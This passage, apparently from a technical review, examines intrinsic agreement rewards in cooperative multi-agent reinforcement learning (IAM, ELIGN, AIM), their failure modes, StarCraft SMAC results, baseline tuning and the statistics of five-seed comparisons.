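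However, the last reward can be very large. If the weighted penalty averages 0.01 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the repayment is about 0.8 after 60 steps but about 54 after 400. A football drill that runs to its limit would end with a reward many times that for a goal. Early in training, agents may also learn that the end of an episode is especially good or bad. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the running average of the intrinsic reward from every step before calculating the repayment.

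They tested PBIM on a single agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A bonus for visiting new places helped the agent explore but could distract it. At the largest bonus weight, the agent converged after 6.07 million training steps with the plain bonus and 1.26 million with PBIM. Once converged, it reached the goal in 62 steps with the plain bonus and 51 with PBIM. Without the running average, PBIM failed at both larger weights. At the smallest weight, the agent converged slightly sooner with the plain bonus, after 1.46 million steps rather than 1.67 million.

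*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to a wider family of conversions. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a correction, so it is unclear how much of IAM's benefit would remain with one. For long episodes, using agreement as the potential is safer than PBIM because it avoids subtracting a large amount of reward at the end.

### Choosing the weight

Zhang and colleagues do not report the value of $\beta$ that they used, so anyone reproducing IAM has to find one. A sensible starting point comes from comparing how much the two kinds of reward vary. The researcher can train briefly with $\beta = 0$ while still calculating the intrinsic rewards, then record the discounted total of each kind for every episode. If $\sigma_{ext}$ and $\sigma_{int}$ are the standard deviations of these totals, the starting weight is

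$$\beta = f\, \frac{\sigma_{ext}}{\sigma_{int}}$$

where $f$ is the desired size of the intrinsic part relative to the team reward, for instance 0.1. With standard deviations of 4 and 8, the weight would be 0.05. If the team never succeeds early on, the value of one success can replace $\sigma_{ext}$.

The right weight can change during training. IAM's penalty grows with the agents' Q-values, which usually start near zero, so with a constant $\beta$ the penalty may have little effect early on and too strong an effect later. Dividing the intrinsic reward by its running standard deviation keeps its scale steady.

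From this starting point, researchers can test weights 3 and 10 times larger and smaller, along with zero. A weight may not carry over to another task, since EMC's starting weights differed by a factor of 500 between StarCraft maps. Luck tends to make the best of several settings look better than it is, so the final comparison with $\beta = 0$ needs new random seeds.

Reducing the weight of the intrinsic reward over time limits the harm if that reward is misleading. Under EMC's schedule, the weight falls to 35% of its initial value after 2 million steps and never reaches zero. Forbes and colleagues note that a smaller weight does not generally guarantee that the best policy stays the same. They describe a method, PIES, that lowers the weight to zero, which restores the original task but also ends any further help from the intrinsic reward.

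A simple schedule is to keep the intrinsic reward at full weight for the first third of training, lower the weight steadily to zero over the second, and use only the team reward for the last. The replay buffer should store the team reward without the intrinsic reward, so that old samples do not keep the higher weight used when they were collected.

Even after the weight on the individual rewards reaches zero, the agents may keep poor behaviour they learned earlier, because by then they explore very little. Increasing exploration again at that point gives them a chance to find something better. If the win rate then falls and stays down, the team was relying on the individual rewards, and it is worth trying to reduce the weight more slowly or to use a potential-based version of the rewards.

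## How an agreement reward goes wrong, and the tests that show it

An agreement reward can rise throughout training while the team gets no better at its task. Several faults can produce the same flat win rate, but each also has more specific signs that a researcher can look for.

### Agreement without information

The easiest way for agents to become predictable is to do the same thing all the time. Tessera and colleagues show how readily agents find this solution in the Prediction Game, which rewards them only for guessing each other's actions. At each step, four agents each choose an action and guess what the other three are choosing. An agent sees only what its two immediate neighbours did a step earlier. The shared reward is

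$$R_t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i} \mathbb{I}\bigl[\hat a^{-i}_t = \tilde a^{-i}_t\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $\tilde a^{-i}_t$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\hat a^{-i}_t$ for agent $i$'s guesses. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. No action is better than any other, so a team earns the full reward if everyone always chooses action 1 and guesses action 1.

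Tessera and colleagues also trained blind agents, which received no observations at all, not even the step number or their own past actions. After training, they replaced two agents in each team with fixed partners. A fixed partner repeats one action for a set number of steps, then moves on to the next, and starts each episode at a random point in its cycle. The average scores were:

| Learning agents | Trained together | With two fixed partners |
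|---|---|---|
| See their neighbours, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| See their neighbours, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent network | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, feed-forward network | 9.23 | 4.62 |

In teams that had trained together, sight added at most about 1 point. The agents that could see had learned to rely on a fixed routine, and their observations revealed little about their actions.

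Scores roughly halved with the fixed partners. If the fixed partners' own guesses also count towards the reward, part of that drop is unrelated to the learning agents. Sight also no longer helped, which is a clearer sign of trouble. The confidence intervals of the seeing and blind agents overlap.

When Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside the cycling partners from the start, recurrent agents learned to follow the cycles, so the networks were capable of more than the earlier agents had learned. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed to predict the fixed partners.

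An agreement reward with a large weight can encourage empty routines, even though the team reward in an ordinary task discourages them. In an extreme case under IAM, an agent's Q-network could ignore its observations, making its Q-values the same in every view, real or imagined. Once the action model had learned those values, the penalty would be exactly 0, the best possible score. Agents can also avoid the penalty by losing sight of each other, if the program gives a reward of 0 when no teammate is visible.

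Researchers can detect the first problem with a measure that Tessera and colleagues call observation–action relevance:

$$\frac{I(o^i_t;\, a^i_t)}{\mathbb{H}(a^i_t)}$$

This is the share of the uncertainty about an agent's action that its current observation removes. If it is much lower with the agreement reward than without it, and memory does not make up the difference, the agents may be settling into a routine. The comparison has to be made within one task because the normal level varies between tasks. Tessera and colleagues measured about 22% of the largest possible value for observations and 33% for memory on a SMACv2-style map, but 69% and 32% in Hanabi. To detect the second problem, researchers can count how often each agent has no teammate in sight.

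### When the team needs to divide the work

Even well-informed agreement can be a mistake. Suppose four agents each deal 6 damage per volley to one of two enemies, and each enemy has 12 health. Two agents can kill an enemy in one volley, so a third shot at the same target is wasted. StarCraft players call concentrating attacks on one enemy "focus fire" and dealing more damage than is needed to kill it "overkill".

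Suppose an agent that prefers enemy 1 has Q-values of (2, 1) for the two attacks, and an agent that prefers enemy 2 has (1, 2). If all four agents see each other and IAM's model estimates their preferences correctly, the distance between two agents is 0 when they prefer the same target and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when they prefer different ones.

| Agents on enemy 1 and enemy 2 | Damage wasted | Enemies killed | IAM's average penalty |
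|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.94 |

The best choice receives the largest penalty. Agents that picked targets at random would split evenly 37.5% of the time, while agents that always agreed would never do so. IAM's reward cannot affect which targets agents choose in a single volley, because it does not depend on the current action, but over a longer battle it favours situations in which everyone prefers the same target.

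With 24 health per enemy, the answer reverses, because four agents attacking one enemy kill it at once, while an even split kills neither. Agents may therefore need to attack the same enemy early in a battle and split up later, as the enemies weaken. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016), which used an earlier set of StarCraft tasks, describes a good strategy for 15 marines against 16 as focusing fire, but spreading the damage once there is enough to kill the target. In its battles between Wraiths, aircraft with 120 health that deal 20 damage per hit, a seventh simultaneous hit on one target is wasted.

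A researcher can sometimes check for this problem before training. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, define the heterogeneity gain as

$$\Delta R = R_{het} - R_{hom}$$

where $R_{het}$ is the best reward the team can earn if its members may divide their effort differently, and $R_{hom}$ is the best it can earn if they must all divide it the same way. Counting kills in one volley, the gain is $2 - 1 = 1$ with 12 health and $1 - 1 = 0$ with 24. It would also be 0 with 12 health if agents could split their fire, because each could deal 3 damage to both enemies. Division pays here because each agent has to choose one target.

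In a simulated navigation task, Amir and colleagues compared teams whose agents had separate networks with teams that shared one. Separate networks did better when the team had to cover several goals and one agent was enough for each, but not when every agent had to go to the same goal. Agents with a shared network could also take different roles once they could sense each other, so a task may still need division of labour even if both kinds of team score equally.

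To test for the problem during training, researchers can record how often agents choose the same target and how much damage they waste, with and without the agreement reward. They can also do a brief run with a small negative weight, which rewards disagreement. If this improves the team's performance, the task probably needs more division of labour than the agents have learned.

### Predictable agents can still divide the work

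The overkill example is a problem for rewards that compare preferences. ELIGN instead rewards predictable outcomes, and agents can divide a job predictably. To test whether they do, Ma and colleagues placed all the agents at the centre of a two-dimensional world and the goals on a circle around them, so every goal was equally far from every agent. Agents trained with ELIGN tended to head for different goals, while agents trained without it moved towards the same one.

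The scores support this only weakly. With three agents, the best version of ELIGN earned 110, compared with 97 for the team reward alone. With five, it earned 357, compared with 328. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors.

Ma and colleagues tested an "own" version, which rewards an agent only for the predictability of its own view, and a "team" version, which averages over the teammates in sight. The own version did best and produced both of the scores above. The team version earned 354 with five agents but only 92 with three, which is less than agents earned with the team reward alone. ELIGN therefore does not seem to prevent division, but there is little evidence that teammates' expectations cause it.

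### Rewarding difference

Other methods reward agents for behaving differently from one another. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (Mai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier ones, EOI and CDS. EOI trains a classifier to predict which agent made an observation, then rewards agents for being easy to identify. CDS rewards a strong link between an agent's identity and its trajectory. *R3DM* (2025) uses intrinsic rewards to encourage agents to take on distinct roles.

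Agents can also behave too differently from one another. Mai and colleagues show this with a game in which four agents start near the entrances of four rooms and have 17 steps to eat as many dots as possible. One room has the most dots, too many for a single agent to clear in time. The best plan is for one agent to leave its nearest room and help clear the fullest one, but EOI's agents took one room each.

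Mai and colleagues' own method, CoDiCon, is inspired by research on constructive conflict, which suggests that moderate competition can help a group make better decisions. At every step, a central network gives each agent a different intrinsic reward, so that some agents rank above others. Two losses keep these rewards apart. One pulls them towards a fixed sequence that is 20% positive and 80% negative, and the other increases their variance. As in LIIR, the network also learns which intrinsic rewards lead to policies that earn more team reward.

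In the four-room game, CoDiCon found the best plan and sent two agents to the fullest room. Mai and colleagues suggest that the agents who went there received higher intrinsic rewards and that the others learned from them. If so, competition worked here by leading two agents to do the same thing.

The right amount of agreement can even differ between pairs of agents at the same moment. In an example from Lin and colleagues, four agents have to reach four goals. Agents 1 and 3 are already heading for goals they can see, while agent 2 is exploring. Agent 4 should act like agent 2 and unlike agents 1 and 3. DCIR allows for this by using a separate factor for each pair.

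### ELIGN's results and mixed teams

An agreement reward can also fail because teammates have different abilities. The clearest evidence comes from ELIGN's tests in the same two-dimensional world, which is 2 units wide. Agents trained separately and could see others only within 0.5 units. In the navigation task, they had to cover as many goals as possible, and in the mixed version of that task they differed in size and speed.

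The other three tasks included opponents. In deception, the agents had to reach a goal without revealing which landmark it was. In predator-prey, they had to escape slower pursuers. In keep-away, they had to occupy a goal while opponents tried to push them off. For these tasks, Ma and colleagues also tested the "opponents" version of ELIGN, whose reward has the opposite sign. The table gives the average scores over five runs:

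| Task | Team reward only | Best curiosity reward | Best ELIGN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | 139 | 134 | 156 (own) |
| Navigation, 5 agents | 460 | 497 | 498 (own) |
| Mixed navigation, 4 agents | 284 | 286 | 312 (team) |
| Mixed navigation, 6 agents | 617 | 703 | 647 (own) |
| Deception, 2 against 1 | 94 | 85 | 102 (team) |
| Deception, 4 against 2 | 167 | 147 | 187 (team) |
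| Predator-prey, 2 against 2 | −4.7 | −3.6 | −2.5 (opponents) |
| Predator-prey, 4 against 4 | −28.8 | −17.2 | −9.1 (own) |
| Keep-away, 2 against 2 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 19.5 (opponents) |
| Keep-away, 4 against 4 | 0.8 | 10.5 | 11.3 (opponents) |

ELIGN has the highest score in nine of the ten rows, but no single version does best throughout, so someone who had to choose one in advance would get worse results than the last column suggests. ELIGN also learned faster in the five smaller tasks. On average, it needed 65 rounds of training to match the best score its rivals reached in 100, with a range of 30 to 97.

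In mixed navigation, ELIGN led curiosity by 25 points with four agents but trailed it by 56 with six. A less accurate model may have caused this change, as Ma and colleagues suspect, but team size alone may explain part of it, because ELIGN's lead also shrank with identical agents, from 22 points with three agents to 1 with five.

The loss is not certain either, because both mixed-team differences are a little less than twice their standard errors. The six-agent result reverses when measured by the average number of goals occupied at each step, which was 0.67 for ELIGN's own version and 0.63 for the curiosity reward that earned the most points.

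Testing six identical agents would separate the effect of team size from that of mixed abilities. Researchers can also measure the model's error separately for each pairing, such as a fast agent predicting a slow one. If the errors are concentrated between unlike agents, a simple remedy is to calculate the agreement reward only among agents of the same type.

Even an accurate model may not be enough for IAM. If the seventh action is an attack for a soldier but healing for a medic, the distance between their values for that action does not measure agreement.

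ELIGN was less reliable when a central value function guided training, as it does in many CTDE methods. It still raised scores in both kinds of navigation and in predator-prey. But in deception, agents trained on the team reward alone scored 117, while those trained with the best version of ELIGN scored 102. In keep-away, the scores were 36 and 25 respectively, though these varied widely between runs.

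### When the model is wrong

A model can also misjudge teammates who are all alike. To test how much accuracy matters, Ma and colleagues added random noise with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 to ELIGN's predictions during training, in one cooperative task and one competitive task. The team's score tended to fall as the model's final error grew.

The relationship is weak. A straight line fitted to the results has an $R^2$ of 0.242 (a correlation of about −0.49), so the model's error accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the scores changed.

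Noise in the experiment's predictions makes the reward more erratic as well as making the model less accurate, and an erratic reward can slow learning whatever it measures. A further run could add equally large noise directly to the reward and leave the predictions unchanged. If the score falls just as far, the model's lower accuracy did not cause the drop in the original experiment.

Ma and colleagues compared each noisy run with a noiseless one. Researchers should also compare it with a run that has no intrinsic reward, as Yu and colleagues did for MAGIC. The second comparison shows whether a poor model only removes the benefit of the intrinsic reward or makes the team perform worse than it would without one.

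In practice, model errors are usually at least partly systematic. IAM's errors tend to grow with the distance to a teammate, and agents can learn to exploit this by bunching together. A typical sign is that the model's estimate of agreement improves but the agreement between the agents' real Q-values does not.

### Playing with new partners

Agents that have agreed on an arbitrary routine should do badly with partners from another training run. Ma and colleagues tested this by forming teams from agents trained with different random seeds. The table compares the mixed teams' scores with those of the original teams.

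| | Navigation, 5 agents | Mixed navigation, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward only, original partners | 460 | 617 |
| Team reward only, new partners | 435 | 561 |
| ELIGN's team version, original partners | 489 | 639 |
| ELIGN's team version, new partners | 512 | 700 |

This is good evidence that ELIGN's agents did not depend on empty routines. Agents trained on the team reward alone lost only 5% and 9% of their scores, so conventions mattered much less here than in the Prediction Game. In the tasks with opponents, agents trained with at least one version of ELIGN also did better with new partners than those trained on the team reward alone.

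ELIGN's scores rose with new partners, though, which is odd because teammates that trained together should do at least as well. Some of the difference probably comes from variation between runs. The scores also do not include curiosity rewards, which did best in the six-agent task with the original partners, so they do not show that agreement is what makes agents adaptable.

### Comparing with a meaningless reward

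An added reward can help for reasons unrelated to what it measures. Hu, Hu and Liao (2021), in *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods*, added random noise to MAPPO's advantage, its estimate of how much better a step went than expected. The noise differed for each agent and contained no information about its teammates. The win rate rose from 25% to 85% on 5m_vs_6m and from 3% to 100% on corridor.

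The researchers suggest that the noise keeps agents from overfitting their policies to a few samples and leads them to explore in different directions. But plain MAPPO was weak. A version whose value function received extra information about each agent reached 89% and 100% without any noise. Someone who had added an agreement reward to the weak version and seen a similar gain might easily have credited it to teammate modelling.

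Researchers have found similar effects in language models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

The fairest comparison is therefore with a reward of the same size that doesn't depend on what the agents do. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes one such design, in which one copy of a model earns rewards for its answers and a second, "yoked" copy receives the same rewards whatever it answers. Similarly, a second team could receive the intrinsic rewards recorded from the first, regardless of its own behaviour. But the two teams will gradually behave differently, so a later gap between them may partly reflect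 what each has practised.

Shuffling is simpler for methods that learn from a replay buffer, such as IAM. The program calculates the intrinsic rewards for a batch as usual, then shuffles them before adding them to the error. Shuffling between steps keeps the size and spread of the rewards but breaks their link with the situation. Shuffling between agents within each step keeps the team's average and changes only which agent receives which reward. If shuffling between agents does no harm, the benefit did not come from giving each agent its own reward.

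### A checklist of controls

Every version needs the same amount of tuning and at least five new random seeds.

1. **Constant reward.** Replace the intrinsic reward with its average value at every step. If this produces the same gain as the agreement reward, the improvement probably comes from the pressure to end episodes early.
2. **Shuffled reward.** Shuffle the intrinsic rewards between steps. The agreement reward should do clearly better than this version, not just better than no intrinsic reward.
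3. **Faded weight.** Save the team partway through training and continue from that point twice, once with the weight unchanged and once with it falling to zero. If the team improves when the weight falls, the reward was holding it back. Plot the weight multiplied by the reward, because some intrinsic rewards shrink by themselves. The one in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) fell smoothly to a low plateau.
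4. **Swapped partners.** Replace one or two agents with agents from another run, and then with fixed partners. Compare the loss in score with and without the agreement reward. A larger loss with it points to a convention. This may be acceptable if the agents will always work with the teammates they trained with.
5. **Agreement against return.** Measure agreement using the agents' real tendencies, converted to probabilities. Then plot it against the team's return for different weights and seeds. Points from a single run can mislead, because agreement and return may both rise simply as training goes on. With only five independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

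The last control is most useful alongside the agreement that the model reports. The likely causes of each pattern, compared with a team that has no intrinsic reward, are:

| Agreement according to the model | Real agreement | Return | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | The reward works as intended, if the shuffled version does worse |
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | The agents share a routine that does not help with the task |
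| Higher | Higher | Lower | The task needs the agents to divide the work |
| Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged or lower | The model misjudges teammates |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher | The gain comes from noise, time pressure or tuning |

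## Results in StarCraft

Adding IAM's reward to QMIX and VDN improved both on several hard SMAC maps. AIM, which feeds its teammate model into the agents' decisions instead of turning it into a reward, beat QMIX's win rate by up to 68 percentage points. But on the map where the gap was that large, QMIX's win rate ranges from 0% to 93% depending on who runs it and with what settings. A large lead over QMIX is therefore weak evidence that modelling teammates helps, unless the researchers set up QMIX well.

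### IAM against other methods

Zhang and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and ran 32 copies of the game in parallel to collect experience. The team of agents received SMAC's usual reward for damage and kills. The published results are learning curves of the median win rate, with the first and third quartiles. There is no table of final win rates, so readers have to estimate the size of each gain from the curves.

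The main comparison set QMIX with IAM's reward, called QMIX-IAM, against these methods:

- QMIX and VDN with no intrinsic reward;
- QPLEX and Qatten, two other factorisations (Qatten uses an attention mechanism to weight the agents' Q-values);
- LIIR, which learns its individual rewards;
- QMIX with EMC's curiosity reward, but without EMC's memory of its best returns;
- QMIX with ELIGN's reward for predictable next observations, added through RA-CTDE.

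QMIX-IAM did best on most maps, including several of the hardest. The curiosity reward improved on plain QMIX only on 6h_vs_8z and 3s_vs_5z. ELIGN's next-observation reward did so only on 3s5z, where agents can do well without looking at the enemy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ELIGN's reward works poorly in StarCraft because observations there contain many numbers, most of which reveal little about an agent's tendencies.

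VDN-IAM beat the other methods on six hard maps, with large gains over VDN on 8m_vs_9m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The comparison is less fair to ELIGN because Zhang and colleagues added the next-observation reward to independent Q-learning here, so VDN-IAM also had the advantage of value factorisation.

A comparison outside StarCraft removes that difference by using the same independently trained learner with both rewards. In three versions of a navigation task, agents with IAM's reward covered more landmarks than agents with ELIGN's. This result is surprising because the agents have to go to different landmarks. It suggests that penalising different preferences does not always stop a team from dividing the work.

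All the StarCraft tests of IAM used the original SMAC maps, not SMACv2. Much of the detailed evidence comes from 8m_vs_9m, where even open-loop agents often won, so IAM could partly be speeding up the learning of a fixed routine there.

### Which part of IAM helped

IAM adds an intrinsic reward and replaces the team's loss with RA-CTDE's separate losses. To check the second change alone, Zhang and colleagues ran QMIX and VDN under RA-CTDE without the intrinsic reward on 2s3z, 8m_vs_9m and MMM2. The results matched those of ordinary QMIX and VDN, as the theorem predicts, so the gains come from the added reward.

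They also tested whether each agent needs its own reward. On 8m_vs_9m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, they averaged IAM's rewards over the team, as EMC does, so an agent that agreed with its teammates received the same penalty as one that did not. Averaged rewards still improved on plain QMIX and VDN, but IAM's usual separate rewards did better.

A third test, on the map 8m_vs_9m, kept RA-CTDE and changed only the reward. The alternatives to IAM's reward included EMC's curiosity reward and random network distillation. In random network distillation, one network learns to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copying error is large for unfamiliar observations, so it serves as a reward for novelty. IAM's reward did best with both QMIX and VDN, but every reward improved on the plain learner.

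Zhang and colleagues conclude that RA-CTDE is a sound way to use intrinsic rewards and that cooperative rewards work better than exploratory ones. However, random network distillation also helped, even though its reward does not depend on what teammates expect. Part of IAM's gain on this map may therefore come from giving each agent some varying reward of its own, much as random noise raised the win rate of a weak version of MAPPO. The experiments do not include a shuffled version of IAM's reward, which would show how large that part is.

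### The three stages of 8m_vs_9m

Zhang and colleagues use 8m_vs_9m, in which eight marines fight nine, to explain how IAM helps. They divide good play into three stages:

1. The marines spread out, so that the enemy divides its attacks among them.
2. They concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time to reduce the enemy's numbers.
3. Badly damaged marines retreat to avoid further attacks and survive longer.

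Concentrating fire takes QMIX the most training, because its agents keep attacking different enemies. With IAM's reward, agents learn it from far fewer samples.

The evidence for this account is a set of images from selected battles. They show that QMIX-IAM's agents can concentrate their fire, but not that the agreement reward causes them to. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often agents chose the same target, and better teams will usually concentrate their fire more, whatever made them better. A stronger test would compare teams of equal strength, for instance by saving a copy of each team when it first wins half its battles. If the agreement reward does make agents concentrate their fire, QMIX-IAM's agents should still share targets more often in this comparison.

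IAM's reward also seems to fit only the middle stage. When a marine with low health should retreat, its healthy teammates should usually keep firing. If the damaged marine re-centres its view on a healthy teammate, its action model may predict an attack while its own Q-values are higher for retreating. The reward then penalises a difference that helps the team. QMIX-IAM still learned to retreat, so either this penalty was small or the team reward outweighed it.

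### AIM on SMAC and SMACv2

Wu and colleagues tested AIM on six SMAC maps and six SMACv2 tasks, again with five seeds. As before, they present most results as curves, but they give win rates for four SMAC maps when comparing belief codes formed from the agent's own history with those formed from the imagined view of the teammate.

| Map | QMIX | AIM, belief from own history | AIM, belief from teammate's view |
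|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0% | 58.7% | 50.4% |
| 3M_vs_2z5m | 32.3% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 87.2% | 94.0% | 89.1% |

The agent's own perspective was better on every map. This result also matters for IAM, whose reward depends entirely on imagined views and may lose information in the same way.

The table also shows that the choice of perspective accounts for less than half of AIM's lead on the three harder maps. On 6h_vs_8z, the weaker version of AIM beat QMIX by almost 54 points, and the better perspective added 14. Most of the lead must come from something the two versions share, which could be the rest of the teammate model, the selection of teammates or simply the additional networks.

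Removing any one of the belief code, the action prediction or the selection of teammates made AIM clearly worse. Among the individual loss terms, the largest drops came from removing the one that keeps the belief code stable over time and the one that gives an agent's own history a high accuracy score. Wu and colleagues did not remove the imagined view by itself. They argue that AIM's success on SMACv2, where unit types have different sight ranges, already shows the imagined view's value, but that success was achieved with the whole method and does not isolate the imagined view's contribution.

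AIM did best on most of the six SMAC maps. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, it beat MAIC and T2MAC, whose agents can send each other messages. Wu and colleagues suggest that messages add little when units are close together. In SMACv2, units start further apart, and AIM still matched or beat the communicating teams. Agents that don't exchange messages can therefore do as well as these communicating agents, although a method that uses messages better might outperform them all.

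AIM also improved MAPPO on SMAC, so its benefit is not limited to QMIX. The comparison includes only one other method that models agents without messages, OMG, which infers the other agents' subgoals. Wu and colleagues trained all of OMG's teammates together, although its original design keeps them fixed. Neither they nor Yu and colleagues, who tested MAGIC, included IAM or ELIGN, so these two recent papers do not show whether a teammate model works better as an input or as a reward.

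### How good QMIX is when tuned

AIM's largest lead is on 6h_vs_8z, where six ranged units called Hydralisks fight eight Zealots, which attack at close range. QMIX won none of these battles in Wu and colleagues' experiments but 58.6% in Yu and colleagues'. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) reports that QMIX reached 93% with changed settings.

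They measured QMIX in three ways. The first stayed close to the original settings. For the second, they searched for good general settings on two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and used them on every map, except that agents explored for longer on 6h_vs_8z. For the third, they tuned QMIX separately on each map. The table compares their results with QMIX's scores in the two recent papers.

| Map | Wu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, original settings | Hu and colleagues, general settings | Hu and colleagues, tuned for the map |
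|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 87.2% | – | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | – | 78.5% | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| 3s_vs_5z | – | – | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 27m_vs_30m | – | – | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | – | 74.2% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| corridor | – | 48.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0% | – | 3% | 75% | 93% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 58.6% | 0% | 84% | 93% |

None of these improvements involved teammate models or intrinsic rewards. Hu and colleagues found that the following settings mattered most:

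- **Optimiser.** This is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the network's weights. Replacing RMSProp with Adam raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points when many copies of the game supplied data in parallel.
- **Multi-step targets.** Ordinary Q-learning relies on the next step's estimated value, which is unreliable early in training. A method called Q(λ) also uses rewards from several steps ahead. Moderate values of λ sped up learning, but a value of 0.9 made it worse.
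- **Exploration.** Lowering the rate of random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Stretching this to a million steps made learning collapse.
- **Network size.** Widening the layers from 64 units to 256 added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.
- **Replay buffer.** Keeping 5,000 past episodes gave more stable learning than keeping 20,000, because old episodes soon stop resembling how the team plays.

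The number of parallel games also affects the results. If a program updates the networks once after each round of games, more parallel games mean fewer updates for the same amount of experience. For example, if training lasts 10 million steps and each battle takes 60, the program makes about 20,800 updates with 8 parallel games but only about 5,200 with 32. Hu and colleagues found that fewer parallel games gave better results for the same number of samples, but training took longer and was less stable.

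Zhang and colleagues ran 32 games in parallel in their IAM experiments. If their QMIX also used RMSProp, which Hu and colleagues found to work poorly with parallel data, it would have learned unusually slowly. IAM's main advantage on 8m_vs_9m was that it needed fewer samples, and a better optimiser might have given plain QMIX much of the same advantage.

### What the tuned scores mean for claimed gains

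On the three maps where both papers report numerical win rates, AIM scores below QMIX with general settings: 94.0% against 100% on 8m_vs_9m, 58.7% against 75% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and 67.6% against 84% on 6h_vs_8z. These results show that a gap of 68 points over QMIX can be smaller than the effect of ordinary tuning. They do not show that AIM is worse than tuned QMIX, because Hu and colleagues used version 4.10 of StarCraft II and warn that their results are not directly comparable with earlier work on version 4.6. Training lengths and ways of summarising the runs may also differ.

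The game version cannot explain every difference between papers. Hu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both used version 4.10 and trained for 10 million steps, but QMIX won 100% of battles on corridor in Hu and colleagues' results and 48.2% in Yu and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues did not tune any method for particular maps, and they averaged the last ten evaluations of each run, whereas Hu and colleagues report medians. MAGIC won 83.4% on corridor and 85.2% on 6h_vs_8z, less than tuned QMIX on both maps. The comparison between MAGIC and MAPPO is more informative because both used the same learner and training settings.

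Tuning can also change which method looks best. Papers reported that QPLEX, Qatten and weighted QMIX each beat QMIX. But when Hu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for each method, QMIX had the highest average score over the nine hard maps and a predator-prey task. It scored 94.9%, compared with 92.7% for Qatten, 92.5% for QPLEX and 90.5% for weighted QMIX. Even VDN reached 91.2%. QMIX-IAM's wins over QPLEX and Qatten are therefore not strong evidence unless those methods were also well tuned.

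The fairest test would add IAM or AIM to QMIX with Hu and colleagues' settings, then spend the same effort tuning that version and plain QMIX. IAM's intrinsic reward adds a weight to tune, so someone who tries five weights should also try five alternatives for plain QMIX, such as different exploration schedules. For AIM, plain QMIX should also get wider layers, so that both teams have about the same number of parameters.

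Tuned QMIX already wins every battle on the maps corridor, MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m, so a new method can only show faster learning there. It can still raise the win rate somewhat on 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and by more on SMACv2.

### What five seeds can show

Zhang, Wu, Hu and Yu and their colleagues all used five runs per method. Suppose a researcher pairs the runs of a new method with those of QMIX. If the methods are equally good, each has an even chance of winning any pair, so the chance that the new method wins all five is

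$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.031$$

This one-sided p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A single loss would change the conclusion, since the chance of winning at least four pairs is 6/32, or about 0.19.

Pairing also makes little sense unless the paired runs have something in common. Two algorithms trained with the same seed soon produce different battles, so their runs are barely related. Comparing every run of one method with every run of the other is then better. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten runs belong to the new method, so if all five outperform all five QMIX runs, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

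Quartile bands can hide how close a comparison is. With five runs, the quartiles are usually the second-lowest and second-highest values, so the band leaves out the best and worst runs. A new method's band might lie entirely above QMIX's even though the new method's worst run scored below every QMIX run and QMIX's best run scored above every run of the new method. The new method would then win only 16 of the 25 pairwise comparisons between runs, with a p-value of about 0.27. Plotting all five runs would avoid this problem.

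Testing on several maps makes a lucky result more likely. If a new method is no better than QMIX on any of six maps, the chance that it wins all five pairs on at least one of them is $1 - (31/32)^6$, or about 17%. A common correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of maps, which gives 0.0083. Five pairs are too few to reach this threshold, but seven wins out of seven would be enough, with a p-value of 1/128, or about 0.0078.

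Yu and colleagues report that QMIX's win rates on the harder maps had standard deviations of about 4 to 5.5 points across seeds. If both methods had a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs each, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/5} \approx 3.2$ points. The difference would then have to be about 7.3 points to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided t-test. If AIM's runs varied that much, its lead of 6.8 points on 8m_vs_9m would fall just short of this threshold, while its lead of 67.6 points on 6h_vs_8z would far exceed it.

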